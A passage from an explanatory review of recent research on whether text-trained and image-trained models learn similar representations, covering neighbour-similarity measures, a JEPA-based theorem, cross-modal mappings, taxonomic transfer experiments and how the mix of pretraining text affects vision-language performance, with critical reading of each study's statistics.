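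They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the detail differently. The drop in shared neighbours is good evidence for this, but their ImageNet results fit it less well. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares the order of all the distances. For photographs within a category, the similarity between text and image models was 77% to 85% of the similarity between vision models. For distances between whole categories, the similarity was 0.79 across modalities and 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models, a ratio of 84%. By this measure, text and image models differ about as much in how they relate categories as in how they organise what lies within them, so the conclusion is somewhat simplified.

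Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia pictures to see whether the trend had continued since 2024. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models fell well below the trend line from Huh and colleagues' models. Guessing the recent models' average score for each of them would have been more accurate than using the line.

### More informative captions

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reply in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend does continue if the captions describe the pictures properly. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captions. One set, DOCCI, has long descriptions carefully written by people. For example, the description of a teddy bear mentions its tattered red bow and the ping-pong paddle beside its arm.

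The table gives the correlation between the share of neighbours a language model has in common with DINOv3 and the language model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Short web captions, rewritten by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 |

The correlation for CC3M was not statistically significant. Since the shortened DOCCI captions did nearly as well as the full ones, caption length cannot be the main reason. Herbst and colleagues think the results depend on whether the captions are clean and describe what is visible. If so, the trend stalled on Wikipedia more because of the captions than because of the models.

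The correlation was higher still, at 0.73, for a test of school science, but there was no significant correlation with GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that models which did well on GSM8K were more similar to vision models. Herbst and colleagues suggest that exams such as MMLU draw on knowledge about things that photographs also show, whereas mathematical reasoning mostly does not. With only 21 models, differences between model families could affect these figures. The correlation of 0.66 for MMLU means that MMLU scores account for about 44% of the variation in similarity.

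Herbst and colleagues used only ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Their results therefore restore the trend in coarse agreement but do not address the collapse in larger collections.

On good captions, the most similar pairs of text and image models scored just above 0.3, compared with around 0.5 for pairs from the same modality. The text models in the text-image pairs had extra training for comparing texts. CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained together to match pictures with captions, scored 0.29 on DOCCI and 0.32 on another set, slightly less than the best separately trained pairs. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer system trained on both modalities, scored 0.45 and 0.41 on the same two sets.

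### Training on two descriptions of one scene

The evidence so far concerns language models as developers already train them. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) ask what kind of training would make text and image models alike, and claim to turn the hypothesis into a theorem. LeCun is a party to this dispute, having criticised language models and proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as another way to train networks. Both he and Balestriero are affiliated with AMI Labs and universities.

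A JEPA trains on pairs of inputs that belong together, called views. It learns to give both views in a pair similar representations, and a second part of the objective keeps it from giving every input the same representation. Unlike a language model, it is not trained to produce missing words.

In Balestriero and LeCun's terms, good views are two separate observations of one scene, such as the captions "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". Bad views are two damaged copies of one observation, such as the first caption with different words blanked out in each copy. Damaged copies share their wording as well as their scene, so a network can match them by encoding the wording. A photograph does not determine how its caption is worded, so the part of a text representation that encodes wording cannot match anything in an image model.

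The theorem concerns several JEPAs, each trained separately on its own modality. It says that they learn the same representation, apart from a rotation (or mirror image), under these assumptions:

- In each modality, different states of the world always produce different observations.
- The training pairs link the same states equally often in every modality.
- Every network reaches the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from rotations.

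A rotation preserves all distances, so under these conditions the neighbour score would be exactly 1. In the proof, each state has its own picture and its own caption, so replacing pictures with captions only relabels the states, and both networks face the same mathematical problem. An extension shows that good views still lead to a shared representation when a state has many captions, provided that each caption identifies its state.

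Of the theorem's assumptions, that proviso is the least true of real text. The harbour town example violates it, as does nearly every caption, because many different photographs fit the same words. Balestriero and LeCun prove a bound for training pairs that differ somewhat between modalities, but they acknowledge that real modalities lose information and that none of their experiments meets all the assumptions. DINOv2, the vision model in most of the experiments, learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views under the paper's definition.

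They also put a number on the cost of encoding wording. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the scene accounts for a text representation with m dimensions, all scaled to the same spread. The average squared distance between matching text and image representations, after the best rotation, is then at least

2m(1 − ρ).

Unrelated representations would be 2m apart, or 64 in an experiment with m = 32. In that experiment, ρ was 0.80 for good views and 0.61 for a network trained to predict the next token of the same captions. The formula gives minimum distances of about 12.5 and 25, and the measured distances were 33.5 and 40.3. Both are above their minimums and in the predicted order, but most of the distance for good views must have other causes.

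Next-token prediction resembles a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with bad views, since the start of a document and its continuation share an author, a topic and a style. The authors note that the comparison is partly loose, because their results about wording assume a different kind of training objective. They treat the comparison as a prediction to test.

For the main test, they trained networks of 109 million parameters on texts that accompany images on the web. The scores below compare these networks with DINOv2, using ten neighbours among the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures.

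| Text model | Training samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of one scene | 21.6 million | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction | 900 million | 0.111 |
| Two damaged copies of one text | 900 million | 0.088 |
| Two descriptions of one scene | 900 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | (not comparable) | 0.154 |

Next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many samples to reach the same score, but only 14 times as much text, because each good-view sample contained three texts. The factor of 42 may be too high. Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model earlier in its training, so it may have reached 0.109 well before 900 million samples. They also tuned the settings only for the good-view model.

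A smaller experiment supports the basic finding. On Flickr photographs with five captions each, networks of the same size trained on the same captions scored 0.232 against DINOv2 when trained with good views and 0.122 when trained with next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in a row raised its score only to 0.132, so pairing the captions was not enough without a training objective that used the pairing.

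The comparison with Qwen2.5 is much less fair. An image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each web image, so the small model learned from descriptions by a system that had processed the pictures. In a smaller-scale comparison, the score dropped from 0.107 to 0.060 when a text-only paraphrase replaced the second description. Training also requires texts matched by scene, and for web text that matching usually relies on the images. The next-token model trained on the same texts, so this does not affect the comparison between training methods.

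The result fits LeCun's case against next-token prediction but fits poorly with his case against text. He and Browning had argued that a system trained on language alone would always have a shallow understanding, but the theorem describes conditions under which a text encoder would learn everything that an image encoder does. How closely real text could meet those conditions depends on how much it leaves out.

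### From similarity to ability

A text model whose representations resemble those of a vision model still cannot process a photograph. The neighbour score compares similarities within each model, so someone must still work out how to convert one model's coordinates into the other's. Huh and colleagues say that a model trained on one modality cannot immediately handle raw data from another, but they predict that the conversion will be simple.

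The mapping between a text model and an image model can be simple enough to find without any matching pairs of pictures and captions. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) sorted pictures into 30 clusters and the captions of other pictures into another 30. They then looked for the pairing of clusters that best preserved the similarities among them. If kitchens are close to food and far from surfing in both models, that pattern helps to identify all three. Starting from this pairing, they refined a single rotation that maps one model's representations onto the other's.

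Across 21 pairs of models, the rotation let text representations of category names label 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The choice of text model makes a large difference, as accuracy was 83.4% when Balestriero and LeCun repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B. Finding the right caption for a particular photograph was much harder. In that same run, an average of about 700 of the 40,504 captions (1.8%) ranked above the correct one. These results are what one would expect if the models share categories but not details, and they show that sharing categories is already useful.

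In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) used matching examples to rotate the representations of separately trained vision and language models into a common space. The resulting similarity scores for images and texts closely followed people's ratings of how well they match, and were close to the scores from models trained on both modalities together.

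In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) directly tested whether one model can act on another's representations, which the evidence above does not show. For each word, they calculated the change in a model's internal activity that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They did this for the text-only Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen vision-language model, then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from Llama's changes to Qwen's. To test the rotation on words they had not used to fit it, they subtracted Llama's change for "dog" from its change for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to Qwen's encoding of a dog photograph. Qwen then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. It reported the new object only in the region of the image where they had added the rotated difference.

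Qwen's model had trained on text as well as images, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test on image classifiers that had never received any text. A word's representation from a language model, once rotated, raised the score of the right category above almost all the others, and the reverse worked too. However, the classifiers had learned from category labels, which reflect how people group photographs under one name, so they had still received some information from language indirectly. It would be more surprising if the method worked on a model like DINOv2, which learned without labels.

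Lower similarity doesn't reliably indicate lower ability either. CLIP's two encoders share slightly fewer neighbours than the best separately trained pairs. But in the comparison by Schnaus and colleagues, CLIP ranked only 0.06% of captions above the correct one on average, against 15.4% for their own method. CLIP is trained to place each picture next to its own caption, and the neighbour score doesn't measure this because it depends only on which other items are close.

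## Naming categories that image training left out

Someone who has read that kestrels are birds and has learned from photographs to recognise a kestrel can also say that a new photograph of a kestrel shows a bird. If text models and image models group things alike, a simple mapping between them might let a text model do the same. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model that combined the two to name specific things in photographs, while withholding the names of the broader categories (*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*).

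### Training without the word "animal"

The 17,336 photographs come from THINGS, a collection of pictures that each show one object. They cover 1,216 specific categories, such as koala and parrot, which fall under 53 broad ones, such as animal, vegetable and furniture. Each training item pairs a photograph with a yes-or-no question, for example "Is there a koala in this image?"

The combined model connects a vision encoder, DINOv2, to a text-only Qwen3 language model through a two-layer network called the mapping. The language model has 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters, or 8 billion in a follow-up. The encoder and language model stay frozen, and only the mapping is trained.

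The experimenters removed questions about broad categories in stages. In one version, they removed these questions for only some members of a category, so a model might train on "bird" with photographs of crows but not parrots. In the other, they removed every question for which "bird" was the right category. Both versions end with the same 23,250 training questions, all about specific categories.

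If the model then receives a new photograph of a dog, DINOv2 divides it into patches and produces 1,024 numbers for each. The mapping converts these into 2,048 numbers per patch, the format in which the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 receives a token. Qwen3 processes these image tokens, followed by the question "Is there an animal in this image?", and answers "yes" or "no".

DINOv2 may well represent dogs and koalas as similar, but it learned without captions or labels, so nothing in it connects that similarity with the word "animal". The mapping was trained on questions about dogs and koalas, but never on a question about animals. Only the language model has trained on text that links "dog" and "koala" to "animal". Always answering "yes" would not pass the test, because it also asks whether the photograph shows other things, such as a tool.

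When Xu and colleagues gave the language model random weights, the combined model still learned the specific categories very well, but it was close to chance on broad categories it had not trained on. With text-trained weights, it stayed above chance on these at every stage of removal. The choice of encoder made no significant difference. SigLIP, which learned from images and text together, did about as well as DINOv2.

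### Reading the scores

The test contains unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so the experimenters report macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" items that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no".

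The paper's baseline is the macro F1 score for always giving the more common answer, which a model can beat by guessing at random. For mammals, the right answer is "yes" to 332 test questions and "no" to 149. Always answering "yes" gives a precision of 69% and a recall of 100%, so the F1 is 82 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the macro F1 is 41. Tossing a coin would score about 48.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 78.4 on broad categories after training on none of them, far above both the baseline of 39.2 and random guessing. The two smaller models scored 78.5 and 88.5 on a text-only version of the test, with questions such as whether a koala is a type of animal.

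These results do not show that the models use a hierarchy of categories. The wrong categories in the questions were chosen at random from the other broad categories, so most were unrelated to the photograph. A model could do well by answering "yes" whenever the word in the question is close in meaning to what the picture shows, though it must still have learned that association from text. Asking whether a photograph of a crow shows a nest would help to distinguish a model that knows crows are birds from one that only associates crows with bird-related words.

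### Swapping the labels

The mapping might translate a photograph of a crow into an equivalent of the word "crow", leaving the language model to infer that a crow is a bird. If so, it should not matter which photographs carry the label "crow". A model trained on photographs of kayaks labelled "crow" should say that a new photograph of a kayak shows a bird.

Xu and colleagues tested this with two kinds of swap. Swaps within a category might label penguins as crows and eagles as cardinals, so every photograph with a bird name still shows a bird. Swaps across categories might label kayaks as crows and hummus as cardinals. Either way, each label still goes with one consistent set of photographs, so the specific labels should be about as easy to learn. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on broad categories, again with none of them in training.

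| Training labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Swapped within categories | 79.8 |
| Swapped across categories | 50.0 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

Swapping labels across categories reduced the model's performance to chance, but swapping them within categories did not lower it. The smaller models showed the same pattern, which rules out the simple-translator explanation.

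A likely explanation is that the mapping can learn to get questions about crows right without its output carrying everything the language model associates with crows. Photographs of birds share beaks, wings and feathers, and the language model's representations of bird names also have something in common. When training covers many birds, the easiest mapping connects what the photographs share with what the names share, and the word "bird" then fits as well. Kayaks and hummus share nothing useful, so the mapping has to learn each label separately, and learning one helps little with the others.

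On this account, vision groups the members of a category together and text supplies the category's name. The differences between categories are consistent with this explanation. Transfer was better for categories whose members had more similar DINOv2 representations, while the language model's text-only score for a category did not predict transfer. Text knowledge was still necessary, as the results with random weights showed. Transfer was also weaker for the three categories at the top of the hierarchy, but three are too few to determine why.

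Swapping names within a category leaves the right answers about broad categories the same as in real life, so it cannot show whether photographs that look alike would support transfer to the wrong broad category. Xu and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale by exchanging whole categories, for example giving bird names to photographs of school supplies. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the same reduced data with correct labels. They point out that the difference is not statistically significant and that both scores exceed the baseline of 34.7. But random guessing would score about 50 here, so the exchanged labels may have produced no transfer. Visual similarity is clearly important, but it may not be enough when visual groupings conflict with those in language.

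The method also works only for concepts the combined model can learn. The experimenters tried to train models on "below" and test them on "above", but the models never learned to recognise "below".

### Classifying photographs with text representations

*Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues, 2026) maps in the other direction, from text to images, and compares many language models. The setup resembles CLIP, except that both networks are frozen. A linear map converts the language model's representation of a phrase, such as "a photo of a zebra", into DINOv2's format. The system then assigns each photograph to the class whose converted representation is most similar to the photograph's own.

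Training raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. For photograph i in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ)],

where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between photograph i and text j, the sum runs over all texts in the batch, and τ is 0.07. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, the fraction is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. The same calculation also runs from each text to all the photographs.

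In the strict version of the test, no class appears in both training and testing. For example, a system trained on images of horses and tigers might have to identify zebras. It can do so only if the language model's representation of "zebra" relates to those of "horse" and "tiger" in roughly the way the animals' appearances relate. The scores below are average accuracies on unseen classes from four collections, which cover animals, bird species, aircraft models and general objects.

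| Source of the class representations | From class names | From articles written by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary codes, no language | 4.5% | |
| BERT-Large (336 million parameters) | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Flan-UL2 (10 billion) | 37.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 39.8% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 42.8% | 45.0% |

The arbitrary codes are the most useful control because they work well as labels for the training classes, but the code for a new class has no relation to the others. With these codes, accuracy on new classes falls almost to chance, so any accuracy above that level depends on how the language model arranges its concepts. CLIP's text encoder, which was trained with 400 million pictures, reached only 46.7% in this framework. Gemma 2 was no more accurate with real Wikipedia articles than with articles written by Llama 3, so the text model had evidently retained most of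 the useful facts.

Language models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also did better on unseen classes, with a correlation of 0.768. Ruthardt and colleagues suggest that vision systems could therefore improve as language models do. The correlation excludes Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which trained on heavily curated and synthetic text. Including them lowers it to 0.523, so MMLU-Pro scores account for 27% of the variation instead of 59%. The medium-sized Phi-3 scored at most 34.5% on unseen classes, slightly less than Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. A better text model usually helps, but apparently not if its training text leaves out what things look like. Many of the models besides Phi-3 are different sizes or versions of one another, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models would be.

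### Half a million captions

The paper's best-known result comes from a looser test, which used a four-layer mapping trained on 563,000 captioned pictures from the web. With Llama 3, it classified 51.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, choosing among 1,000 categories. A CLIP-style model trained from scratch on 2.8 million image-caption pairs reached 16.0%, and the original CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, reached 68.4%. Training the mapping took about an hour on one graphics processor, or about ten hours including the time to run both frozen networks over the data.

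The captions may name the categories in the test, so this result is better evidence of efficiency than of generalisation to unseen classes. The mapping can learn directly which words go with which pictures, and weak language models benefit most. With 2.8 million captions, a small BERT model reached 44.3% on ImageNet and Llama 3 reached 54.5%, a much narrower gap than the one between BERT-Large and Llama 3 in the strict test.

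Results in Chinese are stronger evidence that text knowledge transfers. After training on 8.5 million image-caption pairs, mostly in English, the system classified 38.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly from Chinese category names, compared with 1.4% for the original CLIP. The mapping was trained on little or no Chinese, so the link between Chinese and English names must have come from Llama 3.

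Fine distinctions transferred poorly. The system trained on 563,000 pairs identified 5.1% of car models and 6.5% of aircraft models. This fits the finding that separately trained models agree on broad categories much more than on details.

### What the mapping learns

With 2.8 million captions, a two-layer mapping from text to images reached 52.8% on ImageNet, while one from images to text reached 23.8%. Ruthardt and colleagues think the gap arises because text representations also encode things like syntax, which can't be predicted from an image. A mapping from text to images can learn to discard that information.

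Systems that answer questions about pictures must map images to text, and they seem to avoid the problem by mapping to meanings rather than words. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained mappings from three frozen vision encoders to three frozen language models, then compared the image tokens with the language models' internal representations of words in almost 3 million captions. For one patch of a church tower, the closest match was "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

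Across these systems and six ready-made ones, 68% of image tokens had at least one fitting match among the five closest, compared with 32% when the matches came from the language model's input vocabulary. Even before the first layer, image tokens were usually most similar to text representations from the middle layers, where a word's representation already reflects its context. This held for DINOv2, and the share of fitting matches barely changed when the mapping was linear, so most of the structure was probably already in the two frozen networks. The criterion was lenient because a match also counted if it described something elsewhere in the picture. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the language models use these resemblances when they answer.

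*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, by Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), goes further and attributes the concepts themselves to the vision side. They connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a mapping with 50 million parameters. For a photograph of a dog on grass, they measured how strongly changes in each patch's representation would favour the word "dog" in the output. By layer 12 of 78, the dog patches already favoured "dog". A simple classifier also separated objects from background almost perfectly using only the mapping's output.

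Separating an object from its background is much easier than recognising a dog, though, and with 12 layers the language model could still contribute. The vision side also had help from language. Its encoder came from Kimi K2.6, which takes images and text, and the mapping started from the one that connected this encoder to Kimi's language model. Xu and colleagues found transfer even with an encoder that had no such help, but only where the encoder's groupings matched those in language.

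A frozen language model can also fail because of the mapping. GLM-5.2 initially scored 26.2% on a test of matching points between two pictures. After Lee and colleagues trained only the mapping on 1,000 examples of the task, it scored 56.4%. The language model must therefore already have been able to make such comparisons when given the visual details in a usable form.

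## Which kinds of text prepare a model for vision

The Phi-3 models' weak results in the comparison by Ruthardt and colleagues suggest that a language model's training text affects how useful it is for vision. Comparing ready-made models can't show how, because they also differ in size and design. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred language models, changing the text while keeping most other things the same. The experiments used 500,000 GPU hours.

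### The experiment

Han and colleagues first pretrained each language model from scratch on text alone, usually with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. They then connected it to a vision encoder and trained only the mapping between the two, using a million captioned images. Finally, they fine-tuned the combined model on 3.5 million instructions with answers, about 2 million of which came with a picture. This last stage presumably updated the language model too, since this is where it learned to follow instructions. The pictures could therefore change it, but every model in a comparison received the same pictures in the same order, so differences between models should come from the pretraining text.

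The finished models answered questions about pictures from 16 public benchmarks, which fall into four groups:

- **General** questions ask what an ordinary picture shows.
- **Knowledge** questions are about science and mathematics, often with a diagram.
- **Reading** questions ask about writing and charts inside an image.
- **Vision-centric** questions include counting objects, judging which of two things is closer, and visual puzzles.

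Han and colleagues treat the general and reading groups as mainly perception and the other two as mainly reasoning, though they call this a simplification.

They first varied scale, training models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web pages. Larger models and more text both helped, and average scores ranged from about 27% to 35%. Reading depended much more on the size of the model than on the amount of text. On vision-centric questions, the small models soon stopped improving with more text, while the largest kept improving.

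### One kind of text at a time

Next, Han and colleagues trained 16 models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The table gives their average scores over all 16 benchmarks.

| Training text | Score | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 32.1% | Economics | 30.7% |
| Arts | 32.0% | Politics | 30.5% |
| Food | 31.5% | Literature | 30.5% |
| Web pages | 31.3% | Computer science | 30.3% |
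| Mathematics | 31.1% | Encyclopedia | 30.2% |
| Academic writing | 31.1% | Question-and-answer forums | 30.1% |
| Philosophy | 30.7% | Medicine | 29.9% |
| Law | 30.7% | Biology | 29.8% |

On vision-centric questions, models trained on code scored highest, although code seldom describes anything visible. Models trained on writing about the arts and food came next, and such writing presumably mentions colours, shapes and textures often. These models and those trained on mathematics or academic writing all scored above 42%. Models trained on web pages did best on general and reading questions. The whole table spans only 2.3 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

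### Mixing reasoning and description

The sources suggest that reasoning and visual description are both useful. To vary them separately, Han and colleagues had a language model label passages from a pool of 300 billion tokens. Passages about solving problems in code, mathematics or science counted as reasoning. Passages that name visible things or describe their appearance or arrangement counted as visual, and a passage could have both labels. The model labelled 97% of code passages as reasoning and 4% as visual, compared with 10% and 27% of passages from web pages.

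They then raised the share of one ingredient from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Scores improved as the share of reasoning text rose to about 75%. A little visual text also helped, but further increases added hardly anything.

The experiment's design may partly explain this early saturation. When three-quarters of the text is visual, only a quarter is left for everything else, including reasoning, so the loss of reasoning text may cancel the gain from more visual text. A second experiment avoids this problem by setting the shares of both visual and reasoning text. The table gives average scores for 24 of its 30 blends.

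| Reasoning text | With 5% visual text | With 10% | With 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| 55% | 30.9% | 31.7% | 32.2% |
| 60% | 31.9% | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| 65% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| 70% | 31.9% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| 75% | 31.6% | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| 80% | 31.5% | 32.4% | 32.2% |
| 85% | 31.2% | 31.6% | 31.8% |

The remaining six blends had more visual text. With 60% reasoning text, raising the visual share to 20%, 25% and 30% gave 32.5%, 32.4% and 31.6%. The benefit of visual text therefore seems to level off even when the share of reasoning text stays the same. The drop at 30% may have another cause, because only 10% of that blend was other kinds of text.

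Han and colleagues recommend the blend with the highest score, about 60% reasoning and 15% visual text. It beat the blend with 70% reasoning by only 0.1 points, and all 30 scores lie within two points of each other. Every model also used the same random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. This keeps those elements the same but doesn't show how much the scores would change with another seed.

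In the table, with 10% visual text, the score falls from 32.3% to 31.5% as reasoning text rises from 70% to 75%, then returns to 32.4% at 80%. There is no obvious reason why 75% should be worse than both 70% and 80%, so chance can probably move a score by half a point or more. That is several times the winning margin, so repeating the experiment could easily produce a different best blend.

The broad pattern across blends is more reliable than the choice of a single best blend. Blends with 15% visual text beat those with 5% at all eight levels of reasoning text. If visual text made no difference, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Averaged across the levels of visual text, scores are highest at 60% to 70% reasoning text and about a point lower at 50%.

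### Why code might help

Han and colleagues think that code, mathematics and science teach a model general habits of reasoning that it can apply to any modality. To test this, they asked models to explain their answers to knowledge and vision-centric questions, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, which still left more than nine in ten unsound. The explanations also became more than six times longer on average, though Han and colleagues accept that some of the extra length may be a style picked up from code.

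Another possibility is that code teaches models something about pictures directly, since some programs draw them. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) showed early on that language models can draw by writing code. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write programs that drew shapes, objects and whole scenes. The models managed a row of bicycles and a car-shaped birthday cake, but they had trouble with digits, and their drawings lacked texture and precise shapes.

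The same models were much worse at recognising drawings. Given the code for a person's sketch and a choice of five labels, GPT-4 correctly identified 23.4% of objects and 21.2% of scenes. Random guessing would get 20%. GPT-3.5 did better on scenes, at 38.0%.

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues also trained a vision network on only the models' drawings, blending about 80,000 of them into 1.3 million images. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort ImageNet photographs using the network's representations.

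| Images used to train the vision network | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Language models' drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.6% |
| Language models' drawings, with GPT-4's | 36.2% |
| Abstract images from 21,000 graphics programs | 44.8% |
| Abstract images and all the drawings | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

The figure without GPT-4 is the safest one, because Xu, Peng and colleagues report that GPT-4 was also trained on images. The drawings clearly helped, but abstract patterns from human-written programs helped more. A network can evidently learn a lot about processing photographs from images that do not depict anything, so the 33.6% does not measure how much the language models knew about how real objects look.

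Public code contains many drawing programs, often with comments or names that describe what they draw. A model trained on code may therefore learn to connect words with shapes and positions. Only 4% of the code passages in Han and colleagues' pool had a visual label, though the labelling model could have missed programs that produce pictures without describing them. Training one model on all the code and another on the same code without drawing programs would show how much those programs matter.

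Models have since become much better at drawing through code. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* by Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra satisfied 83.0% of the requirements in a set of drawing prompts without access to its canvas, and 85.6% with it. An AI judge still usually preferred an older image generator's anatomy, lighting and materials. But GPT-6 Astra can take images as input, so its drawings are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

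A third explanation is that code and pictures both have parts nested inside larger parts. Han and colleagues looked for signs of this in the representations, using the same kind of neighbour score as Huh and colleagues. The score was highest with 75% reasoning text, but all the scores lay between about 0.051 and 0.052. With 20 neighbours per item, they differed by roughly 0.02 neighbours at most, which is too little to support any conclusion.

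In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence. They trained vision networks on strings of nested brackets before any images. The networks had to restore missing closing brackets by keeping track of which brackets were still open. This warm-up took 1% of the training budget and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. The brackets carry no information about the world, so the gain can't come from visual knowledge or from reasoning in any ordinary sense.

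Some of the benefit may come from better starting weights. When Shinnick and colleagues skipped training on brackets and instead set the initial weights to imitate patterns found in trained networks, accuracy reached 78.7%. Luo and Shen's experiment with random labels also suggested that text-trained weights mainly make a network easier to train. Both studies trained whole networks on images, whereas Han and colleagues gave a language model the output of an already trained vision encoder, so the explanation may not apply to their result. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that what code contributes is "reasoning".

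### Whether perception and reasoning come apart

Han and colleagues argue that text gives a model two largely separate abilities, reasoning and perception. In their account, reasoning comes from code, mathematics and science, while perception comes from broad and varied text and depends more than reasoning does on later training with images. They offer several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

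Among 105 models with 3 billion parameters, those that did well on general questions tended to do well on reading (rank correlation 0.37), and those that did well on knowledge questions tended to do well on vision-centric ones (0.33). The other four correlations lay between −0.10 and 0.08. Random variation in the scores would weaken all six correlations, so it does not explain why these two are higher than the rest. But even a correlation of 0.37 is modest, corresponding to only about 14% of the variation in rank.

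The correlations also depend on the models being compared. In most of these experiments the total amount of text was fixed, so a model that trained on more code trained on less of something else. If code helps with one group of questions and web pages help with another, replacing web pages with code will raise one score and lower the other, even if a model trained on more of both would improve on both groups. In the scaling experiment, where models and datasets grew, scores on all four groups generally improved. The correlations suggest that different texts help with different questions, but they do not establish that the abilities are independent.

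The comparison of vision encoders is more convincing. The standard encoder, MetaCLIP, learned from captioned pictures, so it might have supplied some of the language knowledge. Han and colleagues repeated the reasoning-text experiment with DINOv2 and with MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in missing parts of images. As the share of reasoning text increased, performance on the reasoning-heavy questions rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders, while performance on the perception questions changed differently with each. The benefit of reasoning text therefore doesn't depend on an encoder that has learned from language.

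To find out what the later training contributes, they had a model sort 5 million picture questions from the fine-tuning data. It labelled 1.8 million as perception, 0.6 million as reasoning and the rest as neither. The table shows how much performance fell, compared with training on all the data, when they removed all the questions of one type.

| Removed from fine-tuning | General | Knowledge | Reading | Vision-centric |
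|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception questions | 4.7% | 1.4% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Reasoning questions | 2.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Removing the perception questions hurt reading and general questions most, as Han and colleagues expected. They conclude that perception depends more on training with images, and visual reasoning more on the earlier training on text. However, they removed three times as many perception questions as reasoning questions, which could explain much of the difference between the two results. Removing the reasoning questions also hurt reading most, although reading is supposed to be a perception task.

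The labels are doubtful too. The sorting model's instructions defined perception questions as those that need "visual speculation or interpretation", and assigned most standard questions, including visual analysis, to the leftover category. That category may therefore include many simple questions about what a picture shows.

MLE-Bench, a new test of perception, has 1,861 questions about which of four things appears in a picture, grouped by how much of the picture the object fills. Among the 16 models trained on a single source of text, the one trained on web pages scored highest. Han and colleagues conclude that varied text helps most with small and medium-sized objects, perhaps because web pages mention many details that other writing leaves out.

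| Training text | Small objects | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 30.7% | 30.1% | 27.8% | 29.8% |
| Mathematics | 30.7% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| Encyclopedia | 28.9% | 29.0% | 29.8% | 29.1% |
| Code | 30.3% | 27.0% | 29.8% | 28.9% |

On small objects, the model trained on web pages only tied with the one trained on mathematics, which rarely describes household objects. On medium-sized objects, the web model beat the next best, which was trained on writing about politics, by 0.7 points, or about five questions. Guessing would get 25%, and all 16 models scored between 27.0% and 29.8%. If 16 equally good models answered this many questions independently, luck alone would typically spread their scores over more than three points. GPT-5 scored 83%, so the questions are answerable, but they were too hard for these small models to show much about the effect of the training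 text.

### The trillion-token test

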